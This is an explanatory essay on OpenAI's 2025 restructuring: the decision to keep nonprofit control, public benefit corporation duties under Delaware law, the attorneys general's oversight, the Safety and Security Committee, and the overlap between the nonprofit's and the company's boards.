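# Philip Hackney on OpenAI's May 2025 decision to keep nonprofit control

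## What did OpenAI decide in May 2025, and how did Philip Hackney respond?

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a charity, and that charity still controls it. In December 2024 the company announced a plan that would have ended the charity's control. On 5 May 2025 it dropped that part of the plan. The nonprofit would stay in charge, and its business would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public benefit. Chief executive Sam Altman told employees that the decision came "after hearing from civic leaders" and after talks with the offices of the attorneys general of California and Delaware, according to an Associated Press report that Fortune (2025) published that day. Attorneys general are the states' chief law officers and supervise charities on the public's behalf.

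Philip Hackney is a professor at the University of Pittsburgh School of Law who writes about tax and nonprofits, the area of law central to this decision. From 2006 to 2011 he worked on exempt organizations at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) Office of Chief Counsel, where he oversaw the drafting of regulations, according to EACUBO's profile *Philip Hackney*. He also helped found the Surly Subgroup, a tax law blog, according to JURIST's *Philip Hackney*. Searches under his name turn up no statement from him about OpenAI, so the doubts that follow are other people's.

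The two main doubts in the wider debate were whether the new company would still have to put OpenAI's mission ahead of its investors' returns, and how much control the nonprofit would have in practice. Not for Private Gain, a coalition that includes legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, raised both in a letter that May. The answers to both depend on what the nonprofit had to begin with.

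### A charity with a business inside it

The charity is OpenAI, Inc., a Delaware nonprofit. Its charitable purpose, meaning the aim to which a charity must legally devote its assets and decisions, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Not for Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), the coalition's first letter to the attorneys general, points out that OpenAI is trying to build AGI, "but building AGI is not its mission." A lab could build AGI first and make a fortune from it without fulfilling this purpose.

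OpenAI's description of its purpose has changed over the years. In *OpenAI may have exceeded the limits of its split corporate structure*, Beaty (2024) reported for the Associated Press that OpenAI, when it incorporated, described its purpose as funding "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". Andrew Steinberg, a nonprofit lawyer at the law firm Venable, told Beaty that a charity may change its plans as long as it reports the changes on its tax returns, which OpenAI had done.

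By 2019 it was clear that the most promising research would cost billions of dollars. OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, took $1 billion from Microsoft, and left the nonprofit in full control. It offered investors unusual terms, telling them to view their money "in the spirit of a donation" and warning that the company might never make a profit, according to Understanding AI's *There may only be two people who can stop OpenAI's for-profit pivot*. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, and the board had the power to decide what counted as AGI.

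OpenAI also capped investors' returns at 100 times their stake, with everything above that going to the nonprofit. It said it expected lower multiples in later rounds, but Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure* reports that in 2023 OpenAI let the cap rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, a rate that would double it in just under four years.

Hardly any investment returns 100 times the stake, so a cap at that level would have little effect at an ordinary company. But OpenAI was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which might return far more. Michael Dorff, who runs UCLA's institute for business law and policy, told Engadget that one could imagine AGI being worth "all the labor of the economy". If anything like that happened, the charity would be entitled to most of the money, because it had the claim on all returns above the cap.

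American law already allowed hybrids of this sort. Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk's lawsuit could be the least of OpenAI's problems*, traces the model to health care, where in 1998 the IRS began letting struggling nonprofit clinics team up with for-profit partners as long as the nonprofit kept final control. Making money inside a charity is therefore not improper in itself, but Jill Horwitz, a law professor at UCLA, told Beaty that the charitable purpose must always come first when the two conflict.

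The OpenAI nonprofit's board had the legal right to fire the chief executive, and in November 2023 it fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, threatened to move Altman and most of the staff to Microsoft. The board gave in, and Altman got his job back along with a new board that was more deferential, in Understanding AI's judgment. The episode mattered to anyone weighing a promise of "nonprofit control" in 2025 because the board had been unable to enforce its decision once the people with the money and the staff opposed it.

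### Why a charity cannot just change its mind

An ordinary company can switch to an unrelated business if its shareholders don't object, but a charity can't do the same because it received donations and a tax exemption based on a particular promise. Chan Loui, who directs UCLA's center on philanthropy and nonprofits, describes a nonprofit's purpose as "a binding commitment made to the public".

The law protects that commitment in two ways, and much of the argument over OpenAI comes from people who consider only one. First, assets that people give to a tax-exempt organization must stay in the charitable sector, so if a charity becomes a business, the business generally has to pay the assets' fair market value to another charity. Nobody knew what that value was for OpenAI. Hetzner reports that the nonprofit's tax return for 2023 listed net assets of $21 million, while investors had just valued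 the for-profit at $157 billion. Robert Weissman, president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, told Hetzner that control alone should command a premium of 20 percent of the business's value, or more than $30 billion.

The second protection concerns the nonprofit's purpose, and a large payment doesn't satisfy it. Dorff told Engadget that a nonprofit's assets "must remain dedicated to the purpose of the nonprofit". The rules for changing a defunct purpose don't help OpenAI, because nobody has yet made sure that AGI benefits everyone. Chan Loui and Horwitz, in *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification*, likewise hold that a charity may abandon its purpose only in extraordinary circumstances, and they saw none here.

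Dorff said he was unsure that paying the nonprofit "any number" would let it do what it is supposed to do without control, and that seems right. For a food bank, money could probably replace control, because it could sell its warehouse at a fair price and feed people from another one. But OpenAI's purpose concerns how one technology turns out, and the nonprofit's most direct means of affecting that was its authority over a company building it. A rich foundation that only makes grants does a different job. The difficulty of replacing control with money is the main reason the December plan ran into so much trouble.

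Most states leave it to the attorney general to sue a charity that strays from its mission, because charities would constantly be in court if any member of the public could sue. Donors mostly can't sue either, because the money stops being theirs once they give it, as Dana Brakman Reiser of Brooklyn Law School argues in a passage that Understanding AI quotes. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars, sued anyway, claiming that Altman had made him specific promises. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to halt the conversion while the case went on, and called it a "toss up" whether any such promise bound OpenAI.

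That left California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it incorporated. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. OpenAI's are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review on 9 October 2024. That December she told the court hearing Musk's case that she was examining whether the transaction fit OpenAI's charitable purpose and its directors' fiduciary duties, meaning their legal duty to serve that purpose rather than themselves.

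This is a thinner safeguard than it sounds. Steinberg told Beaty that regulators looking at a nonprofit board care most about how it reached a decision, and often defer to its judgment if no member stands to gain financially. A board that hires good advisers and keeps its hands clean has a lot of room. (The board had by then discussed paying Altman in equity, its chair, Bret Taylor, acknowledged, though he said it had decided nothing.)

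### The December plan and the May plan

OpenAI published its first restructuring plan on December 27, 2024. It said it needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors putting in such sums wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Dorff was unconvinced, because he did not consider a possible hundredfold return a hardship for investors. But investors were pressing OpenAI to restructure. If it failed to do so within two years, the $6.6 billion it had raised in the autumn of 2024 would turn into debt. SoftBank, the Japanese technology group, later pledged $30 billion but could withhold $10 billion if the conversion had not happened by the end of 2025.

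Under that plan, the nonprofit would have exchanged its authority over the business for shares and done charitable work as "one of the best-resourced nonprofits in history". Not for Private Gain later said that the attorneys general would have lost their oversight and that no rule would have required a majority of independent directors. It added that the plan would, by default, have ended a pledge in OpenAI's 2018 charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first.

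On 9 April, a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. The same month, Not for Private Gain sent the attorneys general of California and Delaware an open letter opposing OpenAI's restructuring plan. On 5 May, OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would keep control.

| | December 2024 plan | May 2025 plan |
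|---|---|---|
| Who controls the business | Its shareholders, with the nonprofit holding only the say its shares carry | The nonprofit |
| Legal form | Delaware PBC | PBC |
| Profit cap | Gone, with ordinary shares in its place | Gone, with ordinary shares in its place |
| The nonprofit's stake | Shares, at a value set by independent financial advisers | A large shareholding, in an amount that independent financial advisers support |

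Only the first row changed in substance. Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who co-wrote the coalition's May letter, stressed this in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Don’t believe OpenAI’s “nonprofit” spin (emergency pod with Tyler Whitmer)*. OpenAI planned to turn the business into a PBC before the announcement and still planned to afterwards. The episode's summary describes the concession as "in itself largely meaningless".

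That goes too far as a reading of the announcement alone. Most of the legal objections were about control. Lawfare fairly describes the difference between the two plans. The December plan would have given the nonprofit a charitable portfolio, while the May plan let it keep its supervisory role over the business. A charity that can still direct the company is in a better position to honor its purpose than one that only holds shares. Whitmer's complaint has force if the control turns out to be nominal, which nobody outside OpenAI could tell in May.

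The end of the profit cap got far less attention, and it may have cost the nonprofit a great deal. Altman told employees that the cap had made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but no longer did with many strong companies in the field. He added that this was "not a sale, but a change of structure to something simpler." Suppose a $10 million stake grows to be worth $3 billion. Under the original cap, the investor keeps $1 billion and the nonprofit gets the other $2 billion. With ordinary shares, the investor keeps all $3 billion, and the nonprofit has whatever its own shares have earned. Those shares could easily leave the nonprofit better off if OpenAI does merely well. But if OpenAI's returns are extreme, as the founders worried they might be, the nonprofit has given up the larger claim unless its shareholding is enormous.

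Dorff had counted control of the business and the rights to the profits from AGI among the nonprofit's most important assets. Under the May plan, the nonprofit would keep control but still trade away its rights to those profits. Keeping control may even have weakened its bargaining position over its shares, because a premium like Weissman's compensates the nonprofit for giving up control.

Altman seemed unworried about money. He told reporters it would "maybe be easier" to raise funds as a fully normal company, but that the new structure was "well over the bar" of what OpenAI needed and that he still expected SoftBank's large investment, according to the Associated Press story on TribLive. Perhaps the cap had bothered investors all along and the nonprofit hadn't, or perhaps they didn't expect the nonprofit to interfere very often.

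### What OpenAI left out

In its announcement, OpenAI gave no figure for the nonprofit's shareholding. It said the nonprofit would control the PBC, but did not specify which decisions the nonprofit could make or block, or what would happen if the two boards disagreed. A commentary in Fortune (2025) the next day asked whether the nonprofit would have any meaningful say over the company's daily activities, and whether its newly announced philanthropic advisers could veto anything. It argued that the new approach "simply pushes the problem out of sight".

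OpenAI also didn't say whether the new company's founding documents would rank the mission above profit. Taylor said only that a PBC "has to consider the interests of both shareholders and the mission", which is a weaker duty than putting the mission first. The documents matter because the law on PBCs is loose and leaves most of the details to a company's own charter, bylaws and shareholder agreements. Dorff had complained that OpenAI said nothing about these documents in December. After the May announcement, in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose*, he credited the board with listening to its critics but still asked for them and wanted the board to commit to more than it had disclosed.

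Ten days after the announcement, OpenAI answered the April petition in a letter to Bonta, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), accusing the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. Jennings kept her review open until 28 October 2025, when she declared that she did not object to the final deal.

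## Did the revised plan keep the duty to put the mission first?

The revised plan kept the duty for the nonprofit's directors but not necessarily for the people running the business. They would have had to put the mission first only if OpenAI wrote that duty into the new company's charter, and in May 2025 it had not promised to do so.

The old duty came from a contract. When OpenAI set up its for-profit subsidiary as a limited liability company in 2019, the operating agreement that governed it said the company's duty to the mission would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". Every investor and employee had to accept this. Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018 and co-wrote the coalition's letters, discussed the clause with Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues in the Lawfare podcast *Page Hedley and Gad Weiss on OpenAI's Latest Corporate Governance Pivot* (2025).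 He said the clause wouldn't have been enough by itself, because the attorneys general couldn't have enforced it. So OpenAI also made the nonprofit the company's manager. The nonprofit's directors had the same duty to the mission and full authority over the business, and two attorneys general could take them to court.

By contrast, section 365 of Delaware's corporate law, in *Public Benefit Corporations*, requires a PBC's directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit in its charter. The section doesn't rank the three. Directors meet their duties if a decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve", which is a very low bar. Owning the company's stock doesn't by itself give a director a conflict of interest when balancing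 these interests.

Section 367 limits who can sue over that balance. Plaintiffs must together own at least 2 percent of the company's shares or, if it is listed on a national stock exchange, the lesser of 2 percent and $2 million worth. At OpenAI's autumn 2024 valuation of $157 billion, 2 percent was worth about $3 billion. A stock market listing would make it far cheaper to qualify, but plaintiffs would still have to be shareholders.

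### A six-month delay under both rules

Suppose a new model is ready. The safety staff want six more months of testing because they think the model might help someone build a biological weapon, and the delay would cost $1 billion in revenue.

Under the old operating agreement, the nonprofit's directors have to choose whatever better serves the mission. If they believe the staff are right about the danger, they have to wait, despite the $1 billion. They may still consider money, because the mission needs it. They may release the model on time if they honestly conclude that more tests would find little, or that the lost revenue would let a more reckless competitor get ahead.

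This is a weakness of the old rule, because a clever executive can turn almost any commercial argument into a mission argument. Axios' *OpenAI governance opens it to state AG pressure* (2025) points out that the business can always claim it needs higher profits to pay for engineers and computing power. But the directors would at least have to make that case, and either attorney general could sue if it looked like a pretext. Investors who disliked the delay would have little to complain about, because they accepted the clause when they invested.

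Under the default rule for a PBC, directors have to inform themselves, which presumably means listening to the safety staff, and then weigh the danger against the $1 billion. They may then wait, and have more freedom to do so than directors of a conventional Delaware corporation, who can look after other people only as far as this helps stockholders financially, according to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change of Control* (2026). They may also release the model because they think $1 billion is worth the risk.

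No attorney general could directly challenge the PBC's directors for putting profit ahead of the mission. The safety staff and the public could not either, because section 365 gives them no claim against directors based on their interest in the public benefit. Large shareholders could sue, but Hedley asked Frazier and colleagues how often shareholders would do so because a company had favored them too much.

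The nonprofit would be the exception. OpenAI had said the nonprofit would be a large shareholder, so it would very probably own more than 2 percent. But to win, it would have to show that the directors were ill-informed or conflicted, or that no sensible person would have approved the release. That would be very hard if competitors were releasing similar models at the time.

When the coalition wrote its letter in May 2025, no reported case had enforced a PBC's public benefit. In July 2026, Delaware's Court of Chancery held in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park* that PBC directors who approve a change of control don't have to maximize value for stockholders, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* (2026). Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing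 Public Benefit Corporations* (2026) explains that the court relied on the same lenient test for directors' decisions. The ruling should reassure directors who want to delay a model, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to force them to delay one.

### The coalition's follow-up letter

On 12 May, Not For Private Gain (2025) sent the two attorneys general a letter objecting to the May plan, and it published the letter three days later, as Frazier (2025) reported in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*. The signatories were Hedley, Whitmer, Dorff, and Vivian Dong and Nathan Calvin of two advocacy groups. Hackney was not among them. OpenAI had disclosed so little that the signatories judged the plan by what would happen under Delaware law's default rules.

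The signatories argued that control over appointments wouldn't restore the mission's priority, because PBC directors have a duty to balance the same interests whether the nonprofit or investors pick them. Firing directors wouldn't help either, they argued, because the replacements would face the same circumstances and "might be required to make the same choice".

They were right about the duty, and OpenAI conceded in its letter that week that PBC directors "must balance three interests". But their point about replacements goes too far, because Delaware law will seldom require PBC directors to choose profit. In the delay example both choices are lawful, so the nonprofit could appoint people who would predictably choose to wait, and a court would very likely leave their decision alone. A board that announced it would never give investors any weight might breach its duty, because it would no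 longer be balancing the three interests. The problem with the default rule is that it doesn't require directors to wait.

Not For Private Gain proposed to fix this with a clause in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, its founding document. Directors and officers would have a duty to put the mission and the OpenAI Charter, the company's 2018 statement of principles, ahead of every other interest. Delaware lets companies put almost any rule about their management in the certificate, as long as it doesn't contradict state law.

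One could reasonably object that a strict ranking contradicts state law, since section 365 calls for balance. But OpenAI and California agreed that October on a narrower mission-only clause for safety and security issues. The California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) describes that clause as consistent with another section of Delaware's corporate law. An attorney general's acceptance isn't a court ruling, but it suggests that the coalition was asking for something feasible.

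The certificate could go further and treat an unconflicted director's failure to balance the three interests as disloyalty or bad faith. Under section 365, such a failure is neither "unless the certificate of incorporation so provides." Delaware companies can excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty. A mission-first clause would require directors who believed the safety staff to wait the six months. If the certificate also had the tougher wording, directors who didn't wait might have to pay damages.

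But a clause about duties wouldn't restore the nonprofit's old control. The nonprofit had run the business as its manager and could give it orders, which a controlling shareholder mostly can't do. Not For Private Gain quoted the Delaware Supreme Court's description of shareholders' control as "often latent and indirect." Shareholders elect directors, can sometimes remove them, and vote on fundamental transactions. The coalition wanted a contract to give the nonprofit at least the powers it held under the old operating agreement, beginning with the power to fire the PBC's directors and executives. Press reports had suggested that the nonprofit might not even be able to fire directors.

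OpenAI clarified on 15 May that the nonprofit alone would appoint the PBC's directors, could remove them at any time and for any reason, and would have to consent to a sale of the company or a change to its mission. Whitmer welcomed this, but told Obsolete in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* that it was "a far cry from the direct control" the nonprofit already had.

A decent reply to Whitmer comes from Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Chan Loui for 80,000 Hours' *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?*. He noted that owners seldom intervene in particular business decisions and instead threaten to replace the chief executive, so a nonprofit that keeps that sort of power may not have lost much. He is probably right about most decisions, but a model release is fast and hard to undo. A manager can stop it the same afternoon, while a shareholder has to replace the directors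 and wait for the new ones to reverse the decision, by which time the model may be out. The threat of dismissal could still deter the PBC's directors in advance if they believed the nonprofit would carry it out.

Reducing the nonprofit's control also leaves the attorneys general with less to enforce, because they supervise the nonprofit and not the PBC, and can only make the nonprofit use the powers it has. Not For Private Gain was right about this too, although the nonprofit's power to remove PBC directors left the attorneys general with more than the coalition had feared. The nonprofit's directors would still owe their first duty to the mission, and an attorney general could argue that they breached it by keeping PBC directors who put revenue before safety. But this would be a very indirect way to get a six-month delay, because the nonprofit would have to remove people for a decision they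 were legally entitled to make. The coalition's alternative was to name another enforcer in the certificate, at least as independent and robust as the attorneys general.

### OpenAI's case for the change

OpenAI's best argument is that it needs more money to keep up with its competitors. In the 15 May letter to Bonta, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that GPT-3, its 2020 language model, used more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1, from two years earlier. By 2025, Meta was planning to spend up to $65 billion on AI in a year, and Google $75 billion. The lawyers added that many potential investors had turned OpenAI down because it couldn't offer them ordinary equity. On this argument, if OpenAI fell behind, companies with no charitable mission would control AGI.

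On this view, the mission requires the restructuring. The lawyers could cite the OpenAI Charter, which says the organization "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have much effect on how AGI turns out. They also pointed to Mozilla, a nonprofit foundation that controls the maker of the Firefox browser, as proof that a charity can pursue its purpose through a business.

Obsolete challenged the claim about reluctant investors, citing a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's October 2024 funding round was oversubscribed. Both could be true, since some investors can turn down a deal even when it is oversubscribed. But in that case the old structure hadn't stopped OpenAI from raising the money it sought.

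Gad Weiss, a fellow in law and business at New York University, made the argument about capital more carefully when he spoke to Frazier and colleagues. Most startups fail, so their investors need enormous profits from the few that succeed. Good engineers can work elsewhere and expect shares that might become very valuable. If a simpler structure brings in money and talent on better terms, OpenAI could build AGI in ways it otherwise couldn't, and society could gain along with investors. Weiss added that being careful about safety is often good business.

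Hedley replied that the old duty already allowed all of this. OpenAI could raise money, sell products and please investors wherever their interests matched the public's. It couldn't serve investors when those interests diverged, and he thought those were the cases where the restructuring mattered. In the delay example, both rules lead to the same decision if the six months of tests would protect OpenAI's reputation and so its profits, but they lead to different decisions if the danger falls mainly on other people.

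Hedley's argument is stronger than Weiss's. Weiss explains why investors want ordinary shares, but not why they need directors who are free to put profit before safety. OpenAI's lawyers mostly complained that its equity was unconventional and hard to understand, and a company can sell ordinary shares while its charter still puts the mission first. Some investors would pay less for those shares, and if money was as tight as OpenAI said, raising less would hurt the mission. The lawyers did not estimate by how much. SoftBank seemed unconcerned about the nonprofit staying in control. Obsolete reported its finance chief as saying that, from SoftBank's perspective, "nothing has really changed".

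Weiss is more convincing when he warns against reading too much into legal defaults, since OpenAI's final documents might protect the mission much better than the statute does, or worse. He also doubted that formal control had ever fully determined who held power at OpenAI, and the failed attempt to fire Altman in 2023 supports this doubt. The old structure was therefore not ideal, but that hardly justifies weakening it.

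### What would count as real control

Legal scholars who welcomed the May announcement still wanted the nonprofit to have more than the right to choose directors. Chan Loui told 80,000 Hours that it should make the final decisions on how OpenAI develops its technology, through a veto or extra votes, however many shares it owned. The nonprofit would leave most of the business alone but could slow or stop work it thought dangerous. She saw no reason for investors to refuse if they sincerely supported what OpenAI was saying about safety, since they would get ordinary shares in return.

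Her veto would do more in the delay example than any other proposal. The safety staff would have to persuade the nonprofit, and the nonprofit could then refuse the release without firing anyone or filing a lawsuit, which could easily take longer than the six-month delay itself.

How well a veto works depends on the people who hold it. Chan Loui wanted the nonprofit to have its own experts and full, candid information about what the company was building. She also wanted a stricter test of directors' independence, because OpenAI's test looked only at whether they owned part of the business, so a director whose other company sold services to OpenAI could pass. Ellen Aprill, a senior scholar at UCLA's law school, told Axios that even with the right rules "it comes down to the board doing its duty", and that money is very enticing.

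Horwitz asked Axios how the nonprofit's purpose would continue to control the subsidiary if the nonprofit only chose directors and decided whether to go public. She had studied nonprofit hospitals that merged with for-profit ones, and concluded that such combinations need outside oversight and that the business should pay for it, because it has the money. That funding matters because an overseer who can't afford to have anyone test the model has little basis for demanding another six months.

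Dorff and Whitmer set their conditions in June 2025, after OpenAI had disclosed that the nonprofit could remove directors, so this power hadn't satisfied them. They repeated the demand for a mission-first charter and asked for an independent enforcer with adequate resources, either the attorneys general or a commission of AI experts. They also wanted the charter to define what it means for AGI to be safe and to benefit everyone. Without that detail, directors with a strict duty to the mission could still release a model on schedule and call it safe enough. Requiring particular tests before a release would make this much harder, and because companies file their charters publicly, outsiders could check what OpenAI had promised.

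## How much control did the nonprofit have after the recapitalization?

After the recapitalization, the nonprofit had strong powers over safety but much weaker ones over the rest of the business. The deal closed on 28 October 2025. Investors and employees exchanged their capped interests for ordinary shares, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The attorneys general obtained 20 concessions from OpenAI before agreeing not to object.

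### The October terms

Only the nonprofit holds Class N shares. As long as it keeps them, it has the powers that OpenAI offered in mid-May over OpenAI Group's directors and mission and over any sale of the company. The memorandum of understanding that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) adds a veto over new shares that carry votes on directors.

The terms on safety went further than that offer. OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation now requires its directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on "safety and security issues". The nonprofit also kept its board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. The committee can demand safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is a member of the nonprofit's board but only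 an observer on OpenAI Group's.

Under these terms, OpenAI Group's directors in the delay example can no longer weigh the shareholders' $1 billion against the danger of a biological weapon. If they believe the safety staff, they have to wait the six months. They can still pass off a commercial argument as a mission argument, which was also the old rule's main weakness. But if they decide to release the model, the committee can stop them, which is close to the veto Chan Loui had asked for. Because the committee's members are directors of a charity, an attorney general could sue them if they let a dangerous model out for commercial reasons.

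The nonprofit has much less control over ordinary business decisions than over safety. If OpenAI Group were short of computing power, for example, it might have to choose between a low-cost service for schools in poor countries and an advertising product that would earn $1 billion more. Serving the schools would spread the benefits of AI more widely, which is part of the mission, but the choice has little to do with safety. Under the 2019 operating agreement, the mission came first in business decisions too, and the nonprofit could have ordered the company to serve the schools. Now OpenAI Group's directors balance the mission against the shareholders' interests, and a court would almost certainly accept either choice. The nonprofit can replace the directors if it dislikes the result, but it can't make the decision itself.

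It isn't always clear whether a decision is a safety issue. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls the result a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan, but expresses regret that the mission-only rule doesn't explicitly cover matters such as lobbying. If OpenAI lobbied against a law requiring safety tests, one could argue that this was a safety issue or ordinary politics, and OpenAI hasn't published a definition that would settle it. The committee's powers also rest partly on a September 2024 board resolution and on a contract between the nonprofit and OpenAI Group that California's attorney general can see but the public can't.

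The nonprofit also lost its special authority over AGI. OpenAI had once reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern and excluded it from Microsoft's licence, which left open the possibility of never selling it. Both arrangements ended. The committee could presumably still block the release of an AGI it considered unsafe. It would have a harder time blocking one that was safe but would make a few people extremely rich and leave everyone else worse off, although that outcome would also defeat the mission.

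### What the attorneys general can enforce

The agreements also gave the attorneys general new ways to check on OpenAI. Senior managers of OpenAI Group must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's board must be available twice a year. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for OpenAI Group or weaker rights for its Class N shares. If OpenAI breaks the agreement, California can take it to court in San Francisco. OpenAI can't end the agreement without the attorney general's consent.

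Not For Private Gain argues that this could mean more oversight in practice, because the attorneys general now have regular meetings and written terms, whereas before they had a power they could choose to exercise. It quotes Bonta's promise to keep "a close eye on OpenAI" and Jennings's remark that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom".

Money may limit how much the attorneys general can check. The nonprofit has to reimburse California for experts, but only for those who review transactions that require 21 days' notice. Horwitz had wanted the business to pay for outside oversight, and this is a small part of that. An attorney general who doubted the committee's judgment about a biological weapon would need other funding to have the model tested.

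### Votes and money

The Class N shares give the nonprofit the same power over appointments no matter how much of the company it owns. Its wealth comes from an ordinary stake of 26 percent. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts that stake at about $130 billion at closing, when the whole company was worth about $500 billion. If the company's value rises by $1 billion, $260 million goes to the nonprofit and the other $740 million goes to Microsoft, which held roughly 27 percent, and to employees and other investors.

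New investors dilute the nonprofit's stake but don't change its right to appoint directors. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain (2026), in its September assessment of the new structure, calculated that if all of that money bought new shares, the nonprofit's stake fell to about 22.3 percent, worth roughly $190 billion. The nonprofit would then get $223 million of each further $1 billion in value.

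The latest reported figure for the nonprofit's assets is lower because it covers an earlier date. On 1 December 2026 The New York Times reported from a new tax filing that the nonprofit held about $167 billion at the end of 2025, making it the largest charity in the United States. It had started 2025 with about $14 million. Its new wealth consisted of $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the Times report at length.

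Those rights are presumably the warrant the nonprofit received in the recapitalization. A warrant is a right to acquire shares later at a set price. This one pays out if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and pays more the further the price has risen. It gives back some of what the nonprofit lost when the profit cap was removed, since it pays out only if OpenAI does extraordinarily well.

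Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed, which might bias the safety committee. The danger seems small, because OpenAI says that only the price at the end of the 15 years counts. A six-month delay now would matter little by 2040 unless OpenAI permanently lost its lead. The nonprofit's ordinary stake is a bigger temptation. If a delay reduced the company's value by $10 billion, the nonprofit would lose $2.6 billion on paper, and a director could even argue that avoiding the loss serves the mission, because the money would have gone to charity.

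Outsiders can't tell whether a 26 percent stake was a fair price for the profit caps the nonprofit gave up, since OpenAI hasn't disclosed the details of those caps. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports an argument that a fair deal would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company. The nonprofit has also given away little money so far. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) committed it to spending $25 billion on health and on protecting society from AI's risks. It gave away about $41 million in 2025, and in March 2026 it said it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year.

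Ordinary shares carry some power over the board, because a two-thirds vote of shareholders can also remove a director. Shareholders other than the nonprofit can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Not For Private Gain warns that investors might use this power against directors who care too much about the mission. That would be difficult if each share has one vote and the nonprofit votes its 26 percent against removal, because investors would need about 67 of the remaining 74 percentage points, including Microsoft's votes and those of nearly every other shareholder. Even then, the nonprofit would choose the replacement.

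A stock market listing could put more pressure on this arrangement. OpenAI filed confidentially to go public in June 2026, according to Inside Philanthropy. The company can sell ordinary shares to the public without changing the Class N shares, and it needs the nonprofit's approval for any charter change that would harm the Class N shares in particular. But the nonprofit's board can give up those shares. The attorneys general can't veto that decision, so they would have to persuade a court that the board had breached its duty to the mission.

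### Two boards with mostly the same people

These powers all depend on directors willing to use them against the company. When the deal closed, the nonprofit had eight directors, and all but Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board.

OpenAI says it chose this overlap "to avoid fragmented governance" and to ensure that the mission and commercial success advance together. This reasoning has some merit, since directors of a separate nonprofit would learn about the business second-hand, perhaps too late to stop a dangerous model. Two boards that disagreed could also give employees conflicting orders. And directors who know the company well and have its trust might find it easier to enforce a refusal than the board that fired Altman did.

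The nonprofit's main power is to remove OpenAI Group's directors, but seven of the eight people who would vote on that would be voting on their own seats. They also have to put the mission first as directors of the nonprofit but balance it against profit as directors of OpenAI Group, as in the example of the schools. Not For Private Gain argues that if the directors turn out to be loyal mainly to the company, the nonprofit's control would be "effectively meaningless" and would mostly protect those directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) describes other charities' concerns about the foundation's independence and accountability.

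The case against overlap is stronger, mainly because nonprofit directors can get the main benefit of overlap, knowing what the company is doing, without sitting on its board. Kolter receives the same information as OpenAI Group's directors, though he isn't one. OpenAI could give every nonprofit director the same arrangement, and they wouldn't have to serve the company's shareholders.

The memorandum's remedies for divided loyalty are fairly weak. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training in their duties to each, but OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer helps provide it. A majority of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, but OpenAI Group's board decides who qualifies. By September 2026 the nonprofit had ten directors, and Not For Private Gain counted six with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Not all of these ties are equally worrying. A late model might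 hurt Taylor's company, Sierra, which builds its chatbots on OpenAI's models, but would probably make very little difference to BNY, the large bank that Robin Vince runs, which uses OpenAI's products.

OpenAI also had until late October 2026 to find a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board. In July it added David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Vince to both boards. In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its own board and to the Safety and Security Committee. He received only a non-voting observer's seat at OpenAI Group. That left nine of the Foundation's eleven directors on both boards.

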